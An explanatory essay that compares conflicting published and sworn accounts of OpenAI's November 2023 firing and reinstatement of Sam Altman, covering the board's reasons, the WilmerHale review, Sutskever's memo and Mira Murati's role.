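# Where published accounts of the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis disagree

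## What happened, and who has given an account of it

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 its board of directors announced that it had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said very little about why. Within five days Altman had the job back, and most of the directors who had removed him had lost their seats. Journalists, former directors, a law firm and sworn witnesses have since described what happened. They mostly agree on the dates and the votes, but disagree about the board's reasons, what the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, did before the firing, and how much concern over AI safety influenced the decision.

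### The board and its powers

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and later added a for-profit arm to pay for staff and computing power. Investors in that arm could earn only a capped return, as Kylie Robison explained in Fortune on the day of the firing. The nonprofit kept control, and its board could dismiss OpenAI's chief executive without asking the investors. Microsoft, the largest investor at $13 billion, had no seat on the board. The directors' duty was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at all economically valuable mental work, benefits humanity. They restated this mission in the announcement of the firing, which VentureBeat reprinted.

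Six people sat on the board that November. Three of them worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research institute. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, named the same six in his 2024 complaint against the company, which HackerNoon republished. The complaint is hostile to OpenAI, but the board's membership is not in dispute.

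OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove a colleague by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. The board had six members, so a majority was four. The three independent directors needed one of the three insiders, and Sutskever joined them. The board had been larger earlier in the year, before Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left. Sutskever later testified that removing Altman had not seemed feasible until a run of departures left a majority who were not obviously Altman's friends.

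### From 16 to 21 November 2023

On 16 November Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman on a video call the next day, shortly before the news went out. The public statement said that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but wanted him to stay as president. He resigned within hours.

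During her two days as interim CEO, Murati pressed for Altman and Brockman to return, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing by Altman.

That same weekend the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival company led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, both formerly of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors about the idea and that a call with Anthropic's leaders followed. He did not know which side had approached the other first. He recalled that Anthropic was excited about the plan but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks ended almost at once. According to press reports from 2023, however, Dario Amodei simply turned the board down.

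On 20 November nearly the whole staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring Altman back. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) put the share at over 90%; the usual count is 745 of about 770 employees. The signers threatened to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft, which had just offered the two men a new AI group. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had signed the termination document four days earlier.

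On 21 November the board agreed to bring Altman back as chief executive under a new board. Its members were Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, as chair; the economist Larry Summers; and D'Angelo, the only one of the four signatories to keep a seat. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats at first, and Altman accepted an investigation. Some accounts, including Musk's complaint, date the change of board to 22 November. The difference is probably due to time zones, since the deal came late in the evening in San Francisco, when it was already the 22nd further east.

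### The accounts and where they come from

The first reporters had little beyond OpenAI's announcement. O'Brien (2023), writing for the Associated Press on 18 November, repeated the company's statement that a review had found Altman less than candid. Robison's article of 17 November collected the theories then circulating. One journalist wondered how much money OpenAI was burning, another noted that Altman had been raising a separate investment fund, and a third had heard of a split between the profit and nonprofit camps. None offered supporting documents. Such reports are good evidence of what people in the industry guessed that weekend, but only weak evidence of the directors' thinking.

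Toner was the first of the departing directors to speak publicly. In December 2023 she alleged that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her during the crisis. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reported this as an "intimidation" tactic. She said far more in May 2024, when she and McCauley published an article in *The Economist* arguing that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves, and she gave a long interview to the TED AI Show podcast. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) highlighted her remark that the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Toner witnessed much of what she describes, but she was also defending a decision that had led to her losing her board seat.

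OpenAI published its own account in March 2024. The new board had set up a Special Committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to review the firing. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and read more than 30,000 documents. No other account is based on so much material. But OpenAI published only a few paragraphs from the committee (the WilmerHale summary), which attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the summary did not explain what caused the loss of trust. OpenAI has released no written report, so readers cannot check the summary against the interviews. The committee was also in an awkward position, because Taylor and Summers had joined the board through the deal that brought Altman back, and the committee later recommended that the full board endorse his rehiring. Sutskever testified that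 he had no reason to doubt the two men's independence, but that he had been too far removed from the review to judge its integrity.

Two books of 2025, Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, are reconstructions, which journalists build from interviews and documents, often with unnamed sources. Readers can seldom check a reconstruction, but Sutskever's questioning allowed a small check of Hagey's. A lawyer read him two sentences from her March 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article, which drew on the book. Sutskever confirmed the first, that he had been waiting for a board that would make it possible to replace Altman. The second said he had expected employees to cheer the firing, and he corrected it, saying he had expected them not to feel strongly either way. He had not spoken to Hagey and did not know who had. Two sentences are a tiny sample, but the result fits what one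 might expect, that reconstructions are more reliable about what happened than about what people felt.

*The New Yorker* published its investigation in April 2026. According to other outlets, it reported on a dossier of roughly 70 pages that Sutskever and others had compiled on Altman for the board. Under oath, Sutskever described a 52-page memo about Altman and a separate one about Brockman. The two page counts may refer to different groupings of the same documents.

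All the sworn accounts come from one lawsuit, *Musk v. OpenAI*, also called *Musk v. Altman*. The case concerned OpenAI's change from a charity to a business. Altman's firing became part of it because Musk's lawyers wanted to show that the board had caught Altman deceiving people, and a magistrate judge ruled the November 2023 events relevant. Both sides took depositions, which are recorded interviews given under oath before trial that lawyers may later play to the jury. In January 2026 the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, including parts of the depositions of Altman, Brockman, Murati, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Several of these people then testified at the trial.

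| Account and author | Date | Access to events | Oath | Interest in the outcome | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First press reports | Nov 2023 | The announcement, public posts, industry sources | No | No direct stake | Names of some sources |
| WilmerHale summary, by the Special Committee | Mar 2024 | Dozens of interviews, over 30,000 documents | No | Members joined the board in the deal that restored Altman | Interviews, documents, any full findings |
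| *Economist* article, by Toner and McCauley | May 2024 | Both voted for the firing | No | Defending their own decision | The board's papers |
| TED AI Show interview, by Toner | May 2024 | As above | No | As above | As above |
| *The Optimist*, by Hagey | 2025 | Interviews and documents | No | No direct stake | Names of some sources |
| *Empire of AI*, by Hao | 2025 | Interviews and documents | No | No direct stake | Names of some sources |
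| Sutskever's deposition | 1 Oct 2025 | Voted for the firing, wrote the memo | Yes | Financial interest in OpenAI | Much of the transcript |
| Other depositions | Taken 2025, unsealed Jan 2026 | Participants on both sides | Yes | Altman and Brockman were defendants, as was Nadella's company | The parts left out of the court file |
| *New Yorker* investigation | Apr 2026 | Interviews and internal papers | No | No direct stake | Names of some sources |
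| Trial testimony | May 2026 | Participants on both sides | Yes | As for the depositions | Little; the court sat in public |

Some claims were first made informally and later repeated under oath. Toner told a podcast that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. Two years later, jurors heard nearly the same claim as sworn evidence, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Toner now faced a penalty for lying about it. But when a witness testifies about what a colleague told him, he swears only that the conversation took place, and the colleague's story remains hearsay.

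### The limits of Sutskever's deposition

Sutskever is the only board member who voted for the firing and wrote down the case against Altman beforehand. He made that case in the 52-page Sutskever memo, which the lawyers labelled Exhibit 19. He sent it only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. His testimony about the memo is important, but only parts of that testimony are public.

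The transcript runs to at least 353 pages. The public copy starts at page 128 and skips from page 132 to 166, from 169 to 300 and from 312 to 349. One excerpt ends after Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asks why the board agreed to resign and reinstate Altman, but before any answer. Sutskever's lawyers had marked the session highly confidential, and they collected the copies of Exhibit 19 at the end of the day. Molo complained that they had not handed over the memo about Brockman, and he declared the deposition unfinished. Sutskever was recalling events from nearly two years earlier. He thought D'Angelo had "most likely" asked him for the memo, but he could not recall the wording of the request.

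Sutskever also testified that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, and that this interest had grown since he left in 2024 to found his own company. On his lawyer's instruction, he declined to say how much it was worth. He had received no legal bills and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers, since he did not know who else would be.

This suggests giving some of Sutskever's answers more weight than others, though it doesn't prove that he shaded any of them. His confirmation under oath that he had accused Altman of a pattern of lying deserves extra weight because it hurt a company in which he had a stake. His concessions to OpenAI's lawyer, for example that the board had rushed the process, were in line with his interest. But they also reflected badly on him, so they are hard to dismiss as loyalty to OpenAI.

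### The lawsuit and its verdict

The jury in Oakland reached its verdict on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of trial and two hours of deliberation. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed Musk's claims.

The legal ground was the statute of limitations, the deadline for bringing a claim. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) gives this deadline as three years. OpenAI had argued that any harm to Musk took place before 2021, The American Bazaar reported. The firing played no part in the question of lateness because it happened in November 2023, only months before Musk first sued. The jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to the verdict form in The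 Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

The court therefore did not decide whether Altman had misled the directors or whether they had good reason to remove him. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes Gonzalez Rogers as saying that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury, but she was referring to its finding about the deadline. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Whether he filed is unconfirmed, and no ruling on an appeal is known as of early December 2026.

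## Why the board fired Altman

Insiders have since given different explanations for the board's charge that Altman lacked candour. Toner says Altman lied to the directors. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to executives and setting them against each other. In its summary of the WilmerHale review, OpenAI described a breakdown in trust without blaming anyone.

These charges overlap, but each requires different evidence. A chief executive can be honest with his board and still play his deputies off against each other, and people can lose trust in one another even when they have all told the truth.

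### Lies to the board and lies to executives

Toner said on the TED AI Show in May 2024 that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. Her examples were the ChatGPT launch, Altman's ownership of an investment fund, inaccurate accounts of OpenAI's safety processes, and an attempt to push her off the board.

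She was more measured under oath. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, quote her video testimony that the directors had no single cause in mind and spoke of "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and resistance to oversight. McCauley's deposition, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported it, closely matches this account. She listed resistance to oversight, lies and senior leaders' worries, and said that Altman's behaviour had led to repeated crises. But the two women made the decision together and later defended it together in print, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent witnesses.

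The first page of Sutskever's memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs, and pitting his execs against one another". Sutskever confirmed in his deposition that he had believed this and had thought Altman should go. Much of his material came from Murati, but he had experienced one episode himself, involving Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher. When OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked what the lie had been, Sutskever answered that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. When she asked whether he saw that as lying, his lawyer objected, the lawyers argued, and he never answered.

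Another entry concerned Dario Amodei's time at OpenAI. Amodei had wanted to run all of its research and have Brockman fired, and Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting those terms. This complaint was about indecision, so the memo covered a wider range of conduct than the word "lying" suggests.

*The New Yorker*'s reporters, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, came to a similar view of the memos. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said that the memos contained no smoking gun, only an accumulation of small things. Such a charge is hard to prove or refute. Toner conceded that Altman could offer an innocent-sounding explanation for any one incident. Three of her examples have drawn public replies detailed enough to test.

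### The ChatGPT launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said of the board. When an interviewer asked Altman about her remarks, he did not deny this. He said OpenAI had thought of the launch as a low-key research preview, and that the underlying model, GPT-3.5, had already been available for about eight months. He also said he had talked a lot with the board about a plan for releasing models.

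Good evidence supports the claim that nobody expected ChatGPT to be a sensation. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, an online essay that checks her claims one by one, cites a report in *The Atlantic* about a staff betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000. The essay concludes that Toner's claim is true but not clearly serious, because nobody has identified a board rule or expectation that Altman broke.

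Zilis, a director at the time of the launch, gave the complaint more weight at the trial. She testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). If she was describing something she saw before she left the board, the directors objected well before anyone needed to justify firing Altman.

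Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. But some of her evidence hurt Musk's case. Local News Matters (2026) reported that she conceded she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

Both sides accept that the directors had no notice of ChatGPT's launch, but they disagree on whether Altman had kept the board informed more generally. He may have discussed the release of GPT-4, the more powerful model OpenAI had already trained, without mentioning that a chatbot would come first. Board minutes might settle this, but none covering the launch are public.

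In her deposition, Toner said of a release that the board had not known about beforehand, "I was used to the board not being informed about things." Local News Matters calls the product "ChatGPT-4", which could mean either ChatGPT or GPT-4. Either way, she was describing a pattern, while headlines about Twitter made one instance of it sound like the reason for the firing.

### The OpenAI Startup Fund

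The OpenAI Startup Fund invests in young AI companies. Altman, rather than OpenAI, was its legal owner until a change that OpenAI announced in April 2024. Toner said that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund, while "constantly" presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company.

In February 2024, OpenAI said it had put the fund in Altman's name because it wanted to start quickly and its structure made this the easiest way. It said the arrangement was always meant to be temporary and that Altman had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. This doesn't address Toner's complaint that the directors didn't know he owned it. No one has directly rebutted her claim, and no published document supports it.

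Toner's other claim, about what Altman said of his own finances, is harder to support. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* found no public statement in which he denied having any financial interest in OpenAI. The closest was at a 2023 Senate hearing, where a senator asked whether he made a lot of money. Altman said he was paid enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI. Toner may have meant private remarks to the board, which outsiders cannot check.

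Altman's Senate answer came up again at the trial. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he confirmed holding an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run. Tech Brew's *Altman’s day in court* reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested Altman had misled the Senate. "No equity" was accurate if it meant shares he held directly, but incomplete. The answer also has little to do with the fund, so it cannot confirm what Toner said about the fund.

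Zilis described a case in which Altman did disclose a conflict of interest. OpenAI was considering a large energy purchase from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he and Brockman had financial stakes. Both men told the board about them and stayed out of the vote. Zilis still thought the deal came "out of left field", because Helion had not shown that it could produce power at scale. She offered this as a reason for doubting Altman's candour, but her account better supports doubts about his judgement.

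### Toner's paper and the attempt to remove her

In October 2023 Toner co-authored a paper on AI safety that mentioned criticism of OpenAI over jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. According to her deposition, Altman asked to speak to her and was concerned about the paper's content while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI. On the podcast she alleged that he then lied to other directors to push her off the board.

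Toner didn't specify the lie she said Altman told, but press reports from 2023 point to a likely one. People with knowledge of the conversations told *The New York Times* that Altman had called other directors and said McCauley wanted Toner gone. When the directors asked McCauley, she called this "absolutely false". *The Wall Street Journal* had a softer version, in which Altman "left a misleading perception" of another director's view. All these sources were anonymous, and *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* points out that they could have been Toner and McCauley themselves. Altman said in May 2024 that he "very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection of events, but he did not say which part was wrong.

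In his deposition, Sutskever remembered the paper mainly for praising Anthropic and said he thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He also said he had discussed asking Toner to leave the board, at least with Altman, and had supported the idea at one point.

Some of the opposition to Toner was real, and it came from Sutskever, who voted with her to fire Altman soon afterwards. That makes it hard to see the firing as a group of friends protecting one of their own. But Sutskever's testimony does not clear Altman of misreporting McCauley's view, because Altman could have done that even with Sutskever's support. Sutskever also could not remember the details of his conversation with Altman. The *Journal* and *The New Yorker* report that the directors later compared notes on what Altman had told each of them, but nobody has published those notes.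 Toner and Altman contradict each other on this point, and the public evidence doesn't show who is right.

The dispute over the paper probably did not start the move against Altman. Toner said it happened in late October, when the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about firing him, and she thought the press had greatly exaggerated the paper's importance. The dispute may still have hardened the directors' view, because they could now compare what Altman had said with what a colleague actually thought.

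### Reading the WilmerHale summary

WilmerHale found that the board's announcement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". The directors had said they fired Altman because they believed he had not been candid. WilmerHale's finding means only that they reported this reason honestly, not that the firm agreed with them.

WilmerHale also concluded, according to the summary, that the board had acted within its "broad discretion" and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are compatible, though they may seem to conflict, because the board could be allowed to fire him without having to, as in most dismissals. OpenAI's bylaws made it easy to find that the board had acted within its discretion, and very little conduct would mandate removal if "mandate" means a legal duty. Neither finding settles the question most people wanted answered, which is whether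 Altman deserved to be fired. A finding that his conduct did not *warrant* removal would have settled it.

The summary also leaves open whether he lied. It refers to a "loss of trust between the prior Board and Mr. Altman" but doesn't state whether the directors' distrust was justified. The phrase fits equally well whether he lied or was honest and the directors misjudged him, though some people have read it as a polite way of calling him a liar.

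WilmerHale found that the board had moved on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The directors had expected the firing to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever blamed the rush on the board's inexperience. He said he had kept his memo from Altman because he feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". The fear may have been reasonable, but it meant that nobody put the accusations to Altman before the vote.

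*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview* reasons that the new board's members knew WilmerHale's findings and kept Altman, so the firm presumably found nothing they considered egregious. This has some force, but the members had also just seen nearly the whole staff threaten to leave over his removal, and they might have tolerated a lot before firing him again.

It is also unclear whether WilmerHale wrote a full report. Toner and McCauley complained in *The Economist* that OpenAI had not released "the investigation report", which implies that one existed, but both had left the board before the review began. OpenAI wrote only that the firm had briefed the Special Committee several times on its progress and conclusions, and that the committee had reviewed the findings. That wording could describe a long document, a set of slides or a series of conversations.

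### Who began it, and when

Toner testified that the events leading to the firing began when Sutskever approached her and confided some of his concerns about Altman. Sutskever's deposition is consistent with this. He said that he had not dealt with Toner often in 2023 before they talked about Altman's management problems, and that he had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year". Bloomberg reported that he told the jury much the same on 11 May 2026.

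Sutskever already had doubts a year before the firing, in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, so his doubts were much older than Toner's paper. They also help explain why the firing looked so sudden from outside, since the board changed in 2023 but his opinion didn't.

Accounts differ on how hard Sutskever pushed. Marantz said on the radio that Sutskever began to "rally the board" against Altman. In Sutskever's less forceful account, he talked to the independent directors, and they then asked him for supporting screenshots. He said he had wanted them to be aware of the problem, though he also believed that termination was the right response. The accounts differ mostly in emphasis, because Sutskever brought the complaint but the independent directors also took an active part by asking for evidence.

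Sutskever's motives are less clear. One was probably personal, since the memo named him among the people Altman had undermined. He told the jury that he felt "a great deal of ownership" over OpenAI. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*, which summarises a CNBC report, he raised concerns about Altman because he feared that the company could be "destroyed". Ortutay and O'Brien link that fear to his later decision to sign the letter supporting Altman's return. Their version is more likely, because Sutskever recalled in his deposition that OpenAI's executives warned the board after the firing that the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back.

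He does not seem to have expected the upheaval. His sworn correction to Hagey's account of how he thought employees would react gives some support to WilmerHale's finding that the board did not foresee it.

### Altman's answer

Altman took the stand on 12 May, the day after Sutskever. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the jury. Molo said this did not answer his question about whether Altman had misled people in business. "I do not think so," Altman replied, according to DW. Molo then said that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, The Mendocino Voice reported.

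Altman made these denials under oath, so he faces the same penalty for lying as his accusers, but the denials are very general. His earlier reply about ChatGPT is more useful because it gives reasons that others can check.

Farrow, who spoke to Altman more than a dozen times for *The New Yorker*, offered an explanation in which both sides are sincere. Altman had talked to him about being a people pleaser and averse to conflict, and Farrow came away thinking that Altman often believes what he is saying at the time. Someone like that might promise two colleagues incompatible things without meaning to deceive either, and both would later feel that he had lied. This could explain the Pachocki episode. It fits the alleged calls about Toner less well, because what McCauley wanted was a matter of fact. If Altman made the claim at all, he either misunderstood her or misrepresented her.

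## What part Mira Murati played

Murati was not on the board and had no vote on Altman's removal. But much of the material in Sutskever's memo came from her, and the directors chose her to run the company once he was gone. Three days after the firing, her name was first on the employees' letter demanding Altman's return. Accounts disagree on whether she took her complaints to the board or only answered its questions, how much of the evidence she supplied, whether she wanted Altman removed, and why she then worked to bring him back.

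### Who approached whom

On 7 March 2024, *The New York Times* reported that Murati had played a "pivotal role" in the firing. Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* (2024) repeated the phrase that September. One of the paper's reporters, Isaac (2024), posted that she had "approached the board with concerns about Sam Altman's leadership" in the weeks before the firing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved in Sam Altman's firing* (2024), the *Times*' unnamed sources said she had also written Altman a private memo questioning his leadership. They said she described him as a manipulator who undermined colleagues when they challenged him, and that the directors feared she and Sutskever might quit.

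Murati answered the same evening on OpenAI's internal Slack. The newsletter Ben's Bites reproduced a passage in which she wrote that individual directors had "reached out directly to me for feedback about Sam" and that what she told them was "all feedback Sam already knew". She denied responsibility for what they did with it. In public she accused former directors of being the paper's sources and of making her a scapegoat to save face.

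The *Times* and Murati disagree about who made the first move. Hagey's reconstruction is closer to Murati's version. Futurism's *Trial by Fire* relates that, in Hagey's account, Sutskever phoned Toner and suggested that she talk to Murati. That fits Toner's sworn statement that the affair began when Sutskever approached her. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarising Hagey's reporting in *OpenAI #12*, wrote that Murati "came to the board with a litany of complaints". Someone who read only one of these summaries could misunderstand what Hagey found.

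Toner's testimony doesn't settle whether Murati went to the board on her own initiative. Toner spoke of concerns that two of Altman's managers "raised to the board", according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, but people can raise a concern when somebody asks them for one. Most likely, Sutskever went to Toner, who then went to Murati, which would make "approached" too strong a word for what Murati did. This helps Murati less than it might seem to, because Sutskever was a director himself, so anything she gave him had already reached a member of the board.

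Her other claim, that Altman knew it all already, is partly true. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a document, revealed through Musk's lawsuit and dated 30 September 2022, in which she listed her complaints about Altman's management, apparently for him to read. Murati wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people "generates chaos and churn", and that OpenAI talked about focus while trying to do everything at once. She asked Altman to bring his worries to her, because "I don't want to find out from others". She also objected to his goal of reaching $100 million in revenue by any route. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers, quoted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), Microsoft had made that sum a condition of its next $10 billion.

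So Altman had known for over a year what she thought of his management. But Sutskever's memo also contained private texts between Altman and Brockman, and rumours about how both men had left earlier jobs. Sutskever got these from Murati too, and they are hard to describe as feedback she had already given Altman.

### The evidence in the memo

Sutskever testified that "most or all" of his screenshots came from Murati, though he could not remember which. When Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, then went through the memo with him page by page, he named Murati as his source for the screenshots of her own written review of Altman, and for the story that Altman had set her against Daniela Amodei while Amodei still worked at OpenAI. At first he could not say how he had got the texts between Altman and Brockman, but he agreed when Eddy suggested Murati. He thought it "possible and likely" that he had shown her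 the finished memo, and he was sure he had shown it to no one else at OpenAI before it went to the board.

According to Field, Toner testified that Murati's conversations with the directors had been "a significant factor" in the decision. Hagey's book says much the same, and adds that the directors "felt they couldn't divulge" that Murati had given them some of their most detailed evidence (the blogger Reece (2025) copied out the passage). The accounts agree well on this question. Two directors who voted for the firing have described Murati's contribution under oath, and she said in her deposition that she stood by her criticisms.

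The directors did little to check whether the material was accurate. The memo suggested that they talk to Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, two OpenAI colleagues. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had, and he had not discussed it with the other directors. One section of the memo accused Altman of "subtle retaliation" after Murati criticised him. Diane Yoon, the head of human resources, had sat in on meetings between Altman and Murati, so she could have confirmed or denied this. Sutskever never asked her because, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

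Hagey seems to tell the same story. In Mowshowitz's summary of it, Altman brought the head of HR to his one-to-one meetings with Murati until she promised not to share her feedback with the board. This may not be independent support for the memo, because Hagey's source may have been Murati or someone who had read the memo. Mowshowitz guessed that Murati had talked to Hagey, but said he had no inside knowledge.

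### How the Y Combinator claim travelled

Outsiders can trace one charge in the memo from start to finish. Sutskever wrote that "Sam was pushed out from YC for similar behaviors", meaning Y Combinator, and listed creating chaos, starting too many projects and turning people against each other. The charge was serious for a board deciding whether Altman's conduct formed a pattern, because it implied that an earlier employer had seen the same faults and acted on them.

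Eddy asked Sutskever how he knew about the events at Y Combinator. The memo cited a conversation in which Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told Murati about them. Murati then told Sutskever, who never spoke to Lightcap. The published pages of the deposition do not show whether Lightcap had seen the events himself or had only heard about them. Sutskever also wrote that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. Murati was his source for that as well, and he did not ask Brockman about it.

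Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator and picked Altman to run it, denied in May 2024 that the incubator had fired him. Graham said Altman had been running Y Combinator and OpenAI at the same time. When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm with Altman as chief executive, Graham said, his wife and co-founder, Jessica Livingston, told Altman to choose between the two, and he agreed to leave Y Combinator. Graham said he and Livingston would have been happy for Altman to stay if he had given up OpenAI instead.

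"Pushed out" and "not fired" could both fairly describe a man whose employers tell him to pick one job, and *The Washington Post* had reported in November 2023 that Graham asked Altman to leave. The accounts do contradict each other about the reason, which was Altman's treatment of people according to the memo and his divided time according to Graham. Graham was directly involved and Sutskever was not, but Graham was also Altman's mentor and was not under oath. His denial makes the memo's version doubtful but does not disprove it.

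The claim about Y Combinator appears in the memo, in Sutskever's deposition and in press coverage of the trial, including Field's list of what Murati passed to Sutskever. All of these go back to one conversation between Lightcap and Murati, so they amount to a single source for what happened there, even if every director had repeated the claim under oath. The *Post*'s report may rest on separate sources, but they are unnamed, so nobody outside the paper can rule out an overlap.

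The accounts of Murati's own role may also not be independent. If she was right that former directors were behind the *Times* report, Toner may have been one of its sources, and her testimony two years later may repeat the same account. Sworn testimony from a named witness deserves more trust than an unnamed source in a newspaper, but it would not be separate confirmation if Toner was the source of both.

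Sutskever later came to a similar view. When Eddy asked why he had not checked the Stripe story with Brockman, he said he had "fully believed the information that Mira was giving me". She then asked about a different charge, concerning the safety review of a new model, and he said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He said secondhand knowledge could be useful but was "an invitation for further investigation". He did not retract the memo, and he said he had learned no new facts that changed his mind about the safety review.

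### Whether she wanted Altman removed

The jury watched Murati's recorded deposition on 6 May 2026. She agreed with much of the case against Altman, including that he pitted executives against each other and undermined her. According to Khaleej Times, she complained of him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Business Insider's version has "a completely different thing" instead of "completely the opposite". This is milder, since a manager may have good reasons to tell two people different things but seldom opposite ones.

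But Murati said she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, and that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification when they removed him. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) quotes her as saying that her criticism was "completely management related". "I was asking Sam to lead," she said. The 2022 document partly supports her. It proposed remedies, for example that Altman "go directly to Mira" when he was unsure how a project was going, and people don't usually write such advice for a boss they hope to get rid of. But she wrote it more than a year before the firing and could have changed her mind by then.

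No witness is reported to have said that Murati asked for Altman's dismissal. In the published pages of his deposition, Sutskever spoke only for himself when he said that Altman should go. The evidence against her is circumstantial. She gave a great deal of damaging material to Sutskever, a director who had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and she probably saw the memo he made from it. Analytics India Magazine reported that she was the only member of the management team to learn of the firing the night before. This suggests that she did not help plan it, but it also means she knew about it before Altman did.

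Her motives for playing down her part have also changed over time. When she answered the *Times* in March 2024, she still worked for Altman, and admitting that she had wanted him gone would have been awkward. By the time lawyers questioned her in 2025, she ran a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab, and no longer needed his goodwill. She freely accused him of deceiving her but still said she had wanted him to stay. This makes her account more believable, although few executives would want a reputation for plotting against their boss.

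Toner unintentionally gave some support to Murati's account. She testified that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, which resembles Murati's statement that she asked for a better justification. But Toner thought that Murati had "a pivotal role to play in legitimizing this decision herself", and complained that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her staff what she had told the directors.

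If Hagey is right, the directors kept quiet to protect Murati as a source and counted on her to calm the staff, while she wanted them to explain themselves first. Mowshowitz points out that protecting Murati gave the directors no reason to withhold their case from Murati herself. At the company meeting after the firing, Murati and Sutskever declined to give substantive answers, according to the summary of Hao's *Empire of AI* on Pedro Doria's wiki.

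### Why she backed his return

The texts from that weekend show that the directors did soon give Murati their reasons. She and Altman exchanged 78 messages over 14 hours, from early Sunday evening to Monday morning. Altman, shut out of her meeting with the board, asked whether things looked "directionally good or bad". "Directionally very bad," she answered. He offered to walk away if that would help. She told him that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you", and that they wanted a new chief executive that night, a "rando twitch guy" (Shear). She hoped Nadella could "help undo this".

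Field puts these messages at around 2.30 on Monday morning. The board chose Shear on Sunday, San Francisco time, so Field may be using another time zone. In any case, Murati had heard the board's reasons before Shear took over, and she kept working for Altman's return. She may have found the reasons inadequate, but she can't have done this simply because the board gave her none.

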